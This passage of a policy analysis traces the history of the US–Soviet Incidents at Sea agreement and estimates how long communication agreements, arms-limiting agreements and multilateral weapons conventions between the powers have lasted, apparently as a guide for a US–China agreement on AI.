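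The agreement faced a harder test after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The next spring, the US Navy sent a landing ship, the USS *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April 1980 and two more incidents later that month. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral S. R. Foley recommended that the Pentagon approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward asked for one.

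M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser in the Pentagon, argued against postponing the annual review. He warned that Moscow could claim a postponement breached the agreement and meant the two sides had to renegotiate it. The review was also the forum for seeking redress for violations, so it made little sense to cancel it because of them. Cifrino won, and the American delegation went to Moscow to discuss the *Harlan County*.

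The Americans cut back the hospitality instead. They declined the lavish social programme outside the capital, which offended the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs. Winkler still describes the talks of 1981 to 1983 as cordial.

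On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 west of Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure set out in INCSEA. Foley, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets stopped. At the 1984 review the Soviet delegation discussed the episode openly and, in the view of one American admiral, did everything it could to preserve the agreement. By then INCSEA was the only direct contact between the two militaries, and officers also used the meetings to raise other matters.

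The most dramatic clash of the decade came in February 1988, when two Soviet warships rammed the US cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* in Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. The American ships were claiming innocent passage, the right of ships to cross another state's coastal waters peacefully. Since 1979 the United States had been sending warships through waters where it disputed other countries' claims, to demonstrate its right to be there. INCSEA applies only to the high seas, so it did not settle who was in the wrong.

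The two navies discussed the ramming at that summer's INCSEA review anyway. A Soviet admiral called such operations "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the American representative, agreed and later recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States in effect stopped insisting on demonstrating it in the Black Sea. McKinney thinks this exchange may be the most useful part of the story for today's disputes in the South China Sea.

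### The reviews since the Cold War

After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia took over the agreement and the annual review meetings became almost a formality. According to a caption in Winkler's 2016 article, the 2012 meeting in Washington was the fortieth annual review. If the numbering is literal, the two navies had met every year since 1973. Moss mentions "breaks of several years", which is consistent with this only if the breaks came after 2012. There is no clear public record of a review in 2014 or 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea and Congress restricted cooperation between the two militaries.

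The meetings had resumed by June 2016, when the Russian navy hosted one in Moscow, and another followed in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017). In April 2016, two months before the Moscow meeting, Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In February 2017 one passed within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea, flying at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. That November, four months after the Newport meeting, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. The resumed reviews weren't stopping this behaviour, though those of the early 1980s reportedly had.

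The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records that delegations met in Washington in July 2019, skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met in Moscow on 25 May 2021. No later review is publicly known. The US Navy had announced several earlier reviews, so five years without an announcement suggest that the meetings stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, though the two navies might also prefer to meet quietly. gCaptain's account of the February 2026 deal to restore contact between senior commanders does not mention resuming the naval reviews.

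In 2022 Winkler accepted that Russia's invasion of Ukraine could justify ending such agreements, but argued that the negotiators had designed INCSEA for exactly this situation, in which a mistake by one captain or aircrew could look like an act of war. Neither government is known to have given notice of withdrawal, so INCSEA has survived legally for 54 years. But the last annual meeting on public record came 48 years after the first, with at least one gap in between, and it is not publicly known whether the attachés still exchange complaints.

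### Why has it lasted?

Winkler attributes much of the agreement's survival to its being run by naval officers. According to McKinney, Winkler considers the attaché channel and the annual reviews essential to its durability. Evidence from the Soviet side supports him. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement politically because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. An institution with its own reasons to protect an agreement will try to repair the damage after a crisis, as the Soviet delegation did in 1984.

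The events of 1980 fit this explanation less well. The head of the US Navy was considering a postponement, but the defence secretary's office kept the meeting on schedule. Naval officers also could not prevent the apparent breaks after 2014 and 2021. They can keep a channel useful only while their governments tolerate it. In *Incidents at Sea*, another review of Winkler's book, Rush points to a more informal influence, the sailors and aircrews who kept encounters safe while their delegations argued over definitions. Good seamanship might have reduced collisions under any agreement, or without one.

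Keeping the reviews private also helped. Mustin could hardly have agreed in public that his own government's operations were provocative, only months after Soviet ships had rammed American ones. But the reviews were not completely secret. Lehman discussed the 1983 review at a news conference three weeks later and even described an American concession. The next year's review still went well, so it seems to have been enough that officers could speak frankly in the meetings.

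The agreement also places formally equal obligations on both sides, and both navies changed their conduct after complaints. Moscow did not get the fixed distances it wanted and was still asking for them 45 years later, but it valued the arrangement enough to repeat it. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements with eleven other NATO members, beginning with Britain in 1986. Russia signed the one with Turkey in 2004.

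INCSEA's modest demands explain why it remains in force better than they explain compliance. It does not limit the size of either fleet or its weapons, and because it sets no fixed distances, the side that wanted to watch closely could still do so. But it does require each navy to give up harassment, which is sometimes a useful way to send a message. When Russia wanted to send one after 2014, its pilots flew close to American ships. Moscow had no need to withdraw first, because it could break the rules with few consequences and would have gained almost nothing by leaving.

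A shared interest in moving freely explains more of the agreement's record than the other explanations do. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had a fleet operating far from home, so it needed the same freedom of the seas as the United States. This interest was weakest close to Soviet shores, where the Soviet navy was protecting its approaches and American ships had come to observe. The well-documented incidents happened there, in the Barents Sea in 1980, off Sakhalin in 1983, off Crimea in 1988, and in the Baltic and Black Seas after 2014. The pattern may partly reflect the sources, since American ones would naturally record more of what happened to American ships near Russia. It still suggests that the rules worked best where the two navies were in similar positions.

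The comparison with AI depends on which incidents the channel covers. When a runaway AI agent or a criminal group threatens both the United States and China, the two are in similar positions and each would want the other's warning. Their positions differ when one government's secret programme has caused the incident, because a warning from that government would reveal information the other wants.

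### The sister agreement of 1989

Washington and Moscow tried to extend the method from ships and aircraft at sea to all their armed forces. The heads of the two militaries signed an agreement in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990. The text, which the United Nations published as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), deals with four hazards that can arise when the two forces operate near each other in peacetime:

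- troops, ships or aircraft that enter the other country's territory by accident or because of an emergency;
- lasers that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment;
- dangerous obstruction inside a "special caution area", a region that both sides have agreed to treat with particular care;
- interference with command and control networks, the communications that commanders use to direct their forces.

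The agreement covers communication in far more detail than INCSEA. It lists the radio frequencies that pilots, captains and ground units should use, and provides stock phrases and signals in case they have no common language. If one side reports a laser or interference with its networks, the other must investigate, and must stop the activity if it is responsible and the activity could cause harm. The rest of the design closely follows INCSEA. Complaints go through the defence attachés, a joint military commission meets every year, and either side can leave with six months' notice.

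On paper, the 1989 agreement has most of the features that supposedly made INCSEA durable. Military officers run it, the duties are equal, and it limits no weapons. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime*, a University of Maryland paper on the two agreements, singles out INCSEA as largely successful more than four decades after its signature. The 1989 agreement's joint military commission has no comparable public record of meetings or of complaints that changed anyone's behaviour. The commission may have met in private, but these features alone evidently do not guarantee that an agreement will be visibly used.

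One likely reason INCSEA fared better than the 1989 Dangerous Military Activities agreement is that it was needed more often. The United States and the Soviet Union designed the 1989 agreement for the Cold War's military standoff, which was ending as it took effect, and for rare events such as a patrol straying across a border. Their ships, however, met every day, so each INCSEA review had a year's worth of encounters to discuss and officers had a practical reason to return. An AI incident channel reserved for emergencies would, like the 1989 agreement, be needed too rarely. Regular discussion of smaller incidents would give officials a reason to keep meeting and let them practise before a serious one.

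## How long have agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted as a class?

The hotline and INCSEA have each lasted more than half a century, but they are a poor sample of agreements between Washington and Moscow, because people remember them largely for having survived. A much less well-known 2013 arrangement resembles the planned AI incident channel more closely than either. American and Russian computer emergency teams were to share technical warnings about threats to critical systems. The two governments were also to exchange information about cyber incidents through the 1987 risk reduction centres, so that neither would misread an incident and start a crisis. *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, a catalogue from Harvard's Russia Matters project, lists the working group responsible as suspended in the wake of the Ukraine crisis, which began in 2014.

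Survivorship bias, which means judging a class by the members that still exist, makes communication agreements look more durable than they are. Arms treaties can look less durable than they are, because the best-known ones are famous partly for how they ended, while few people have heard of two nuclear testing treaties that remain in force. Listing the agreements by a fixed rule before looking up what happened to each helps correct both errors.

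### The roster

The table covers formal agreements between the two governments that created lasting duties on military or nuclear matters. It excludes multilateral treaties and informal arrangements, such as the one on cyber incidents. START I and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles gained parties when the Soviet Union broke up, but the table includes them because Washington and Moscow negotiated them alone. Most of the dates come from Russia Matters, a chronology by the Arms Control Association (a Washington advocacy and research group), and the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue written for the US Congress. The table counts years in force up to early December 2026.

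| Group | Agreement | In force from | Ended | Manner of ending | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and conduct | Hotline memorandum | June 1963 | – | In force | 63 |
| Communication and conduct | Accidents Measures Agreement | September 1971 | – | In force | 55 |
| Communication and conduct | INCSEA | May 1972 | – | In force | 55 |
| Communication and conduct | Prevention of Nuclear War | June 1973 | – | In force | 53 |
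| Communication and conduct | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | September 1987 | – | In force | 39 |
| Communication and conduct | Ballistic missile launch notices | May 1988 | – | In force | 39 |
| Communication and conduct | Dangerous Military Activities | January 1990 | – | In force | 37 |
| Communication and conduct | Notice of major strategic exercises | January 1990 | – | In force | 37 |
| Arms-limiting | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | October 1972 | June 2002 | US withdrawal | 30 |
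| Arms-limiting | SALT I Interim Agreement | October 1972 | October 1977 | Expiry; both sides kept observing it | 5 |
| Arms-limiting | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | December 1990 | – | In force | 36 |
| Arms-limiting | Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | December 1990 | – | In force | 36 |
| Arms-limiting | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | June 1988 | August 2019 | US withdrawal | 31 |
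| Arms-limiting | START I | December 1994 | December 2009 | Expiry; successor 14 months later | 15 |
| Arms-limiting | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | June 2003 | February 2011 | Replacement by New START | 8 |
| Arms-limiting | New START | February 2011 | February 2026 | Expiry, after Russian suspension in 2023; no successor | 15 |
| Arms-limiting | Plutonium disposition agreement | July 2011 | October 2025 | Russian withdrawal, after suspension in 2016 | 14 |
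| Signed, never in force | SALT II | – | – | US Senate never voted on it (signed 1979) | 0 |
| Signed, never in force | START II | – | – | Russia renounced it in 2002 (signed 1993) | 0 |

Neither government is known to have left any of the communication and conduct agreements. For most of them, the confirmations in Russia Matters date from January 2020, and neither side has publicly announced a withdrawal since. In the least familiar, the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, both governments promised not to threaten each other with force and to consult urgently if relations ever risked a nuclear conflict. It provides for no regular meetings or notices, so outsiders cannot tell whether the governments still use it.

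Most of the arms-limiting agreements dealt with strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers that can reach the other country's homeland. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze missile launchers at existing levels, and START I cut each side to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. SORT lowered the ceiling to between 1,700 and 2,200, and New START lowered it to 1,550. The INF Treaty abolished a category of shorter-range land-based missiles. The plutonium agreement required each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium.

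All the agreements that limited forces or stockpiles have ended. The two agreements still in force limit the size of underground nuclear explosions, with weapons tests capped at 150 kilotons, but there have been few tests to restrict. Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on American tests in 1992, and the Congressional Research Service reported in September 2025 that every president since had said he would keep to it.

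### How the ABM and INF treaties ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. The treaty banned nationwide defences and, after a 1974 amendment, let each side defend one site with up to 100 interceptors. A nationwide defence became more attractive in Washington after North Korea tested a three-stage missile in August 1998.

In 2001 George W. Bush's administration asked Russia to join it in setting aside the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Russia wanted to discuss amendments instead, and reportedly would have insisted on a say in which American tests were permissible. Bush announced the US withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and it took effect six months later. The treaty was still working as its negotiators had intended, and the United States left because it no longer wanted the treaty's limits, not because of cheating.

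The INF Treaty started unusually well. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them under intrusive inspection. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then, after Washington named it, denied that it had flown to a prohibited range.

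Moscow made its own accusations, saying that American missile defence launchers in Europe could also fire cruise missiles, that some target missiles used in defence tests resembled banned weapons, and that armed drones amounted to ground-launched cruise missiles. The United States rejected the charge about the launchers. According to American officials, Russia began deploying the 9M729 missile in late 2016. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would end the treaty, citing both Russian violations and China's missiles. He gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

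The treaty therefore survived for five years after the first public accusation. Its commission met in 2016 and 2017 to discuss the missile but settled nothing. INCSEA's annual reviews had sometimes changed how crews behaved, but a captain can easily keep a greater distance next time, whereas Russia would have had to give up a weapon it had already developed and, by the American account, deployed.

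### New START and the missing successor

New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused a US invitation to resume them. In January 2023 the State Department reported that it could not certify Russian compliance, although it thought Russia was probably still below the warhead limit. On 21 February Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He accused the West of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine and also cited British and French nuclear weapons.

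When Russia suspended New START, it stopped sharing data and attending consultations but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" because the treaty had no provision for one, and withheld American data in return. The treaty remained in force, but without most of the measures that let each side check the other. American intelligence nevertheless concluded that Russia had not exceeded the limits by the end of 2023.

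The United States and Russia used New START's only extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's limits after it expired if the United States did the same. On 5 February 2026, the day it expired, Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending it, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records. Russia's foreign ministry said that neither party was bound any longer, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and Russia agree to restart military communications*.

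A week later Russian officials said they would stay within the limits as long as Washington did. Antiwar.com's *State Department Official* reported that Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, denied there was any "gentlemen's agreement" to do so. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there were still no talks on a replacement.

Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way discussion of nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It contained no arms reductions or timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, Reuters reported. The next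 day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three countries, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT.

The declaration was weaker than one the same countries had made with Britain and France in January 2022. The earlier statement used the same sentence about nuclear war, but added that they wanted to work towards a world without nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that the five powers have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

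A week before the summit, Russia was reported to be discussing a mutual commitment with China and the United States to restrict the use of AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which cited the *South China Morning Post*. Accounts of the declaration mention no such commitment. The summit therefore adds nothing to the roster, since it created no limit that could later fail.

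### What counts as an ending?

An agreement can end without having failed. SALT I's five-year term ran out in 1977, but both governments agreed to keep observing it while they negotiated SALT II. SALT II never entered into force, but they later pledged to respect it too, and that pledge lasted until Ronald Reagan abandoned it in May 1986. Counting only the time each agreement was legally in force gives five years for SALT I and none for SALT II, which understates how long they restrained both governments.

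START I expired 14 months before its successor took effect. SORT's early end should not count as a failure, because New START replaced it with a ceiling about 30 per cent lower.

The plutonium agreement, by contrast, lasted longer in law than in practice. Putin suspended it by decree in October 2016, and a law at the end of that month set preconditions for resuming it, according to RFE/RL's *Putin Signs Law Suspending U.S.-Russian Plutonium Agreement*. Russia formally withdrew only in October 2025, nine years after it had stopped taking part.

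Part of the commitment may have survived Russia's withdrawal from the agreement. In a 2016 decree, Russia pledged not to use the plutonium for weapons or any other military purpose, and that pledge appears to still apply, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025).

### The exit rates

The communication and conduct group has about 378 agreement-years, and the arms-limiting group has about 190. The table below gives the results under different definitions of failure. If an agreement ends in a way that a definition does not treat as failure, its years up to that date still count. If a definition treats suspension as failure, we stop counting an agreement's years when a party suspends it, which lowers the total.

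| Group | What counts as an exit | Exits | Agreement-years | Annual exit rate | Ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and conduct | Any formal ending or suspension | 0 | 378 | 0 to 0.8% | At least 92% |
| Arms-limiting | Withdrawal only | 3 | 190 | 1.6% | 85% |
| Arms-limiting | Withdrawal, or expiry with nothing in its place | 4 | 190 | 2.1% | 81% |
| Arms-limiting | Withdrawal or suspension | 4 | 177 | 2.3% | 80% |
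| Arms-limiting | Withdrawal or any expiry | 6 | 190 | 3.2% | 73% |
| Arms-limiting | Any legal ending, including replacement | 7 | 190 | 3.7% | 69% |

The figures for communication agreements use the rule of three because there were no exits to count. Dividing three by 378 agreement-years gives an upper bound of 0.8 per cent a year on the exit rate, and exp(−0.08) gives a lower bound of about 92 per cent on survival over ten years. Stopping the count in January 2020, when Russia Matters last confirmed most of these agreements, would raise the upper bound only to 0.9 per cent.

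The result is somewhat worse if an agreement counts as ended once the parties stop using it. If INCSEA lapsed when its annual reviews apparently stopped after May 2021, the group has one exit in about 373 agreement-years, or 0.3 per cent a year. The equivalent upper bound for one exit is about 4.7 divided by the agreement-years, so the rate could be as high as 1.3 per cent and ten-year survival as low as 88 per cent. This calculation assumes that the other seven remain in use, including the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, whose joint commission has no comparable public record of meeting.

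The choice of definition matters much more for arms limits, where it changes the ten-year survival rate from 85 to 69 per cent. The definition should depend on the deal. The September 2026 understanding on AI has no published term, so it cannot expire, and counting withdrawals and suspensions fits it best. With a five-year cap on computing power, the question would be whether the two governments would renew or replace it in time. Washington and Moscow continued to observe SALT I informally after it expired, took 14 months after START I expired to bring a replacement into force, and had no replacement ready when New START expired.

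Different expiry terms also complicate the comparison between the groups. The communication agreements either have no end date or, like INCSEA, renew automatically, while most of the treaties limiting strategic forces had fixed terms, so it is fairer to compare withdrawals. There have been no withdrawals from the communication agreements, but there would have been about six by now at the arms-limiting group's rate.

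### How firm are the arms-limiting figures?

Three withdrawals are too few to estimate the withdrawal rate precisely. Even if every agreement-year were independent, they would be statistically compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.3 to 4.6 per cent a year, which implies ten-year survival of 63 to 97 per cent. Counting all seven endings gives a range of 47 to 86 per cent.

The two testing treaties also make the agreements look more durable on average. They supply 72 of the 190 agreement-years, but they restrict tests that neither government has recently shown much wish to conduct. Without them, the withdrawal rate rises from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent a year, and the rate for all endings from 3.7 to 5.9 per cent. Ten-year survival falls to 78 per cent if only withdrawals are counted and 55 per cent if all endings are. These lower survival figures are a better guide to a binding limit on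 AI, because such a limit would constrain a government in a way that a cap on very large nuclear tests probably does not.

The withdrawal rate has also changed over time. The arms-limiting agreements had no withdrawals in about 77 agreement-years before 2002, and have had three in about 113 agreement-years since. The rate since 2002 is therefore 2.7 per cent a year, which implies that an agreement has a 77 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If expiry and replacement also count as endings, the rate since 2002 is 5.3 per cent a year and the chance of lasting ten years is 59 per cent.

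The withdrawals came long after the agreements took effect. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years, and the plutonium agreement lasted fourteen, though Russia suspended it after five. Seven of the nine arms-limiting agreements lasted at least ten years. The other two were SALT I, which had only a five-year term, and SORT, which a stricter treaty replaced. Simply counting the agreements that survived their first decade therefore gives a more favorable estimate than the formula, which spreads late withdrawals evenly over an agreement's life. The count also includes decades when relations between Washington and Moscow were better than they are now, and better than relations between Washington and Beijing may be in the 2030s.

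### One relationship, many agreements

The agreement-years behind these figures are not independent. The INF withdrawal, the suspension and end of the plutonium agreement, and the collapse of New START were all part of the deterioration in relations that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. If related failures are counted as one, the arms-limiting agreements have had only two episodes of failure: the American decision on missile defence and the breakdown after 2014.

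Some of the agreements also depended on each other by design. Putin won the Russian parliament's approval for START II in 2000 partly by promising to leave START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Russia renounced it the same month the United States left. SORT had no inspections, so each side relied on START I for information about the other's forces. Launch notices under the 1988 agreement still go through the risk reduction centres, so closing the centres would remove the channel for sending them.

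The most extreme assumption for the communication group is that all eight agreements survive or fail together. They would then count as a single agreement observed for 63 years. The upper bound on the annual failure rate would be three divided by 63, or 4.8 per cent, and the lower bound on ten-year survival would drop from 92 to 62 per cent.

That assumption is too pessimistic, because ordinary hostility evidently does not end all the agreements together. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, its foreign ministry promised in the same statement to keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The American withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties did not end any of the communication agreements either. A direct war is the event most likely to end them all, but since 1963 Washington and Moscow have not fought one, so there is no record of how the agreements would fare. The floor therefore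 belongs somewhere between 62 and 92 per cent, and no formula can place it more exactly.

The finding that communication agreements last longer than arms limits is more reliable than the rate for either group, because dependence among the agreements affects the comparison less. Both groups were exposed to the same invasions, sanctions and changes of government, and only the arms limits ended. The rates describe only the relationship between Washington and Moscow, so a forecaster who applies them to the United States and China is assuming that the two relationships will behave alike.

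### Agreements that never started

The exit rates are measured from entry into force, so they leave out several agreements that never took effect. Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both legislatures approved START II, but Russia's ratification law made it conditional on Senate approval of agreements related to the ABM Treaty, which no president submitted. Other agreements entered into force only after long delays. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years from signature, and the plutonium agreement took almost 11.

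Two of the eleven arms-limiting agreements that Washington and Moscow signed never took effect. The chance that a signed agreement enters into force and then avoids withdrawal for ten years is about 70 per cent (9/11 multiplied by 85 per cent). If any legal ending counts as failure, the chance of success falls to about 57 per cent.

Two of the ten signed communication agreements, the memoranda on the joint data centre in Moscow, never operated. Counting survival from signature therefore lowers the floor for ten-year survival from 92 per cent to about 74, before any allowance for dependence between agreements. Both memoranda concerned the same project, so this is one failure counted twice. That failure still suggests that a communication agreement between rivals is at greater risk before it begins operating than in the decade afterwards.

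Including less formal arrangements lowers the figure further. In 2009 Washington and Moscow set up a working group on arms control and international security, which, like the one on cyber incidents, ended because of the Ukraine crisis. Adding both working groups to the eight survivors and the two unused memoranda makes twelve arrangements, of which eight, or 67 per cent, lasted ten years. The list is still incomplete, because Russia Matters could not establish whether a 1994 declaration on no longer aiming missiles at each other, or a 2017 understanding about a dividing line in Syria, was still being followed.

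Two working groups are far too few to calculate a separate rate, but both stopped within about five years, while the formal agreements survived the same crisis. The September understanding on AI currently looks more like the working groups, because its legal force is uncertain and it has no published exit procedure.

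## How often do states leave broad multilateral treaties?

The ABM Treaty ended when the United States left in 2002, because only one party remained. A broad multilateral convention can continue after members leave. Its record therefore depends on whether a forecaster counts only the end of the convention as failure, or also the departure of any party or of a great power.

The 1997 Ottawa convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is still in force and has 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). However, five European states have left it since December 2025. No great power has left, but only because the United States, China and Russia never joined.

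For a deal between the United States and China, exits by great powers matter most. When Estonia leaves a landmine ban, more than 160 other states remain bound by it, but if the United States or China leaves a two-party deal, the other has no partner left. Evidence on the resilience of large institutions therefore transfers poorly. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), a study of 532 international organisations, found that withdrawals don't generally make an organisation more likely to die, though the exit of a founding member does. Both members of a US–China deal would be founders, and the deal would count as dead from the start, because the study treats any organisation with fewer than three members as dead.

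### What the treaty registers show

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer made the first systematic count of treaty exits in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). He found 1,547 exits (formally called denunciations or withdrawals) from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. States deposited 32,021 ratifications in those years, about 21 for every exit.

Exits look rarer when counted by treaty instead of by membership. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had lost any party through denunciation. Yet from 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average. Both figures can be true because some treaties lost many parties.

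For treaties with many members, the equivalent of an agreement-year is a party-year, meaning one state's membership of one treaty for one year. Helfer compared the exits in each five-year period with all the ratifications registered up to then, rather than counting party-years. In ten of the twelve periods, exits equalled 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of those ratifications. Dividing by five gives a rough exit rate of 0.1 to 0.3 per cent per membership per year, with no upward trend.

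Many of those exits had no political significance. Some labour and maritime conventions automatically cancel a state's membership of the old version when it ratifies a revised one, and foreign ministries occasionally withdraw from treaties that no longer matter. By the end of 2004, states had left 14 per cent of the treaties concluded in the first five years after the Second World War and a smaller share of later ones. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, but the older ones had also had more time to lose a party.

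Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses newer data and separates routine exits from contentious ones. It records 1,430 withdrawals from 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and classes 572 of them as unilateral, meaning that one state left while the others remained bound. Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications, more than twice Helfer's total, although both relied on UN records. Withdrawals come to 1.9 per cent of ratifications in Schmidt's data and 4.8 per cent in Helfer's, so a forecast based on either figure depends heavily on how the data were coded.

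States leave security treaties less often than other treaties. Schmidt identified a first unilateral exit from 222 of 2,579 treaties, or about one in 12. Of the 244 security treaties, states had left nine, or about one in 27. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington study of more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, also found that states left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security ones. The states most prone to leaving were often among the most committed to international cooperation, including Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands.

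States that leave a treaty face a measurable penalty. Schmidt compared the remaining members of a treaty with similar states outside it, before and after another state left. Over the seven years after the departure, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements to which the departing state already belonged. States outside the treaty didn't change their behaviour. Much of the penalty for leaving therefore comes from the other members, and a two-party deal has only one other member.

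Exits from international organisations are rarer still in absolute terms. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. States carry out only about one in ten of their threats to withdraw, because they usually make threats to bargain for change. About half of the states that do withdraw eventually return.

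### The weapons conventions

Of the treaties in these registers, conventions on weapons and dual-use (civilian and military) technology most resemble a broad agreement on AI. The table lists ten of them and counts notices of withdrawal given by the end of 2025, including those that took effect in early 2026. Membership figures are approximate.

| Convention | What it restricts | In force since | Parties | Exits | Membership of the US, China and Russia |
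|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | Nuclear tests except underground | 1963 | 125 | 0 | US and Russia |
| Outer Space | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | 1967 | 115 | 0 | All three |
| Non-Proliferation | Spread of nuclear weapons | 1970 | 190 | 1 (North Korea) | All three |
| Seabed | Weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor | 1972 | 95 | 0 | All three |
| Biological Weapons | Development and possession | 1975 | 190 | 0 | All three |
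| Environmental Modification | Altering the environment as a weapon | 1978 | 80 | 0 | All three |
| Chemical Weapons | Development, possession and use | 1997 | 193 | 0 | All three |
| Ottawa | Anti-personnel landmines | 1999 | 165 | 5 | None |
| Cluster Munitions | Production, possession and use | 2010 | 110 | 1 (Lithuania) | None |
| Arms Trade | Exports of conventional arms | 2014 | 115 | 0 | China |

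North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is disputed. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving at once. The treaty requires three months' notice, and the other parties have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, so it makes sense to count this as an exit regardless of its legal status.

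Multiplying each convention's current membership by its years in force gives about 57,000 party-years, which is too high because states joined gradually. If average membership was four-fifths of the current figure, the total is about 45,000. With seven exits, the annual rate is then 0.016 per cent, or roughly one exit per 6,400 party-years. Four-fifths is a guess, but if average membership was half the current figure, the rate would still be only 0.025 per cent.

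| What counts as failure | Failures | Exposure | Annual rate | Ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The convention ends | 0 | 410 agreement-years | 0 to 0.7% | At least 93% |
| Any party leaves for the first time | 3 | 385 agreement-years | 0.8% | 93% |
| A particular party leaves | 7 | About 45,000 party-years | 0.016% | 99.8% |
| The US, China or Russia leaves | 0 | 917 party-years | 0 to 0.3% | At least 97% |
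| The US or China leaves a convention they share | 0 | 201 agreement-years | 0 to 1.5% | At least 86% |

The 99.8 per cent figure is the most likely to mislead. It is the chance that an average member will still belong after ten years, but the average member is a small state with none of the weapons these conventions cover. Most members have no reason to leave because the conventions never stopped them from doing anything they would otherwise have done.

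The last row is the closest comparison to a bilateral agreement because it counts only the years in which the United States and China belonged to the same convention, starting with China's accession to the Outer Space Treaty at the end of 1983. These total about 201 years across six conventions, and neither country left any of the six. By the rule of three, ten-year survival is at least 86 per cent. This floor is no better than the 92 per cent floor for communication agreements between Washington and Moscow. The apparent advantage of broad conventions comes largely from counting their many other members.

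These years aren't independent either. If all six shared memberships would either last or end together, the record would shrink to 42 years and the lower bound on ten-year survival would fall to about 49 per cent. That is probably too pessimistic, since a country leaving any of these treaties would also be leaving an agreement with more than a hundred other states.

The clean record also depends on leaving out regional treaties. The United States and Russia both left the Open Skies Treaty, and Russia left the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, but neither was open to most countries.

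### Why five states left the landmine ban

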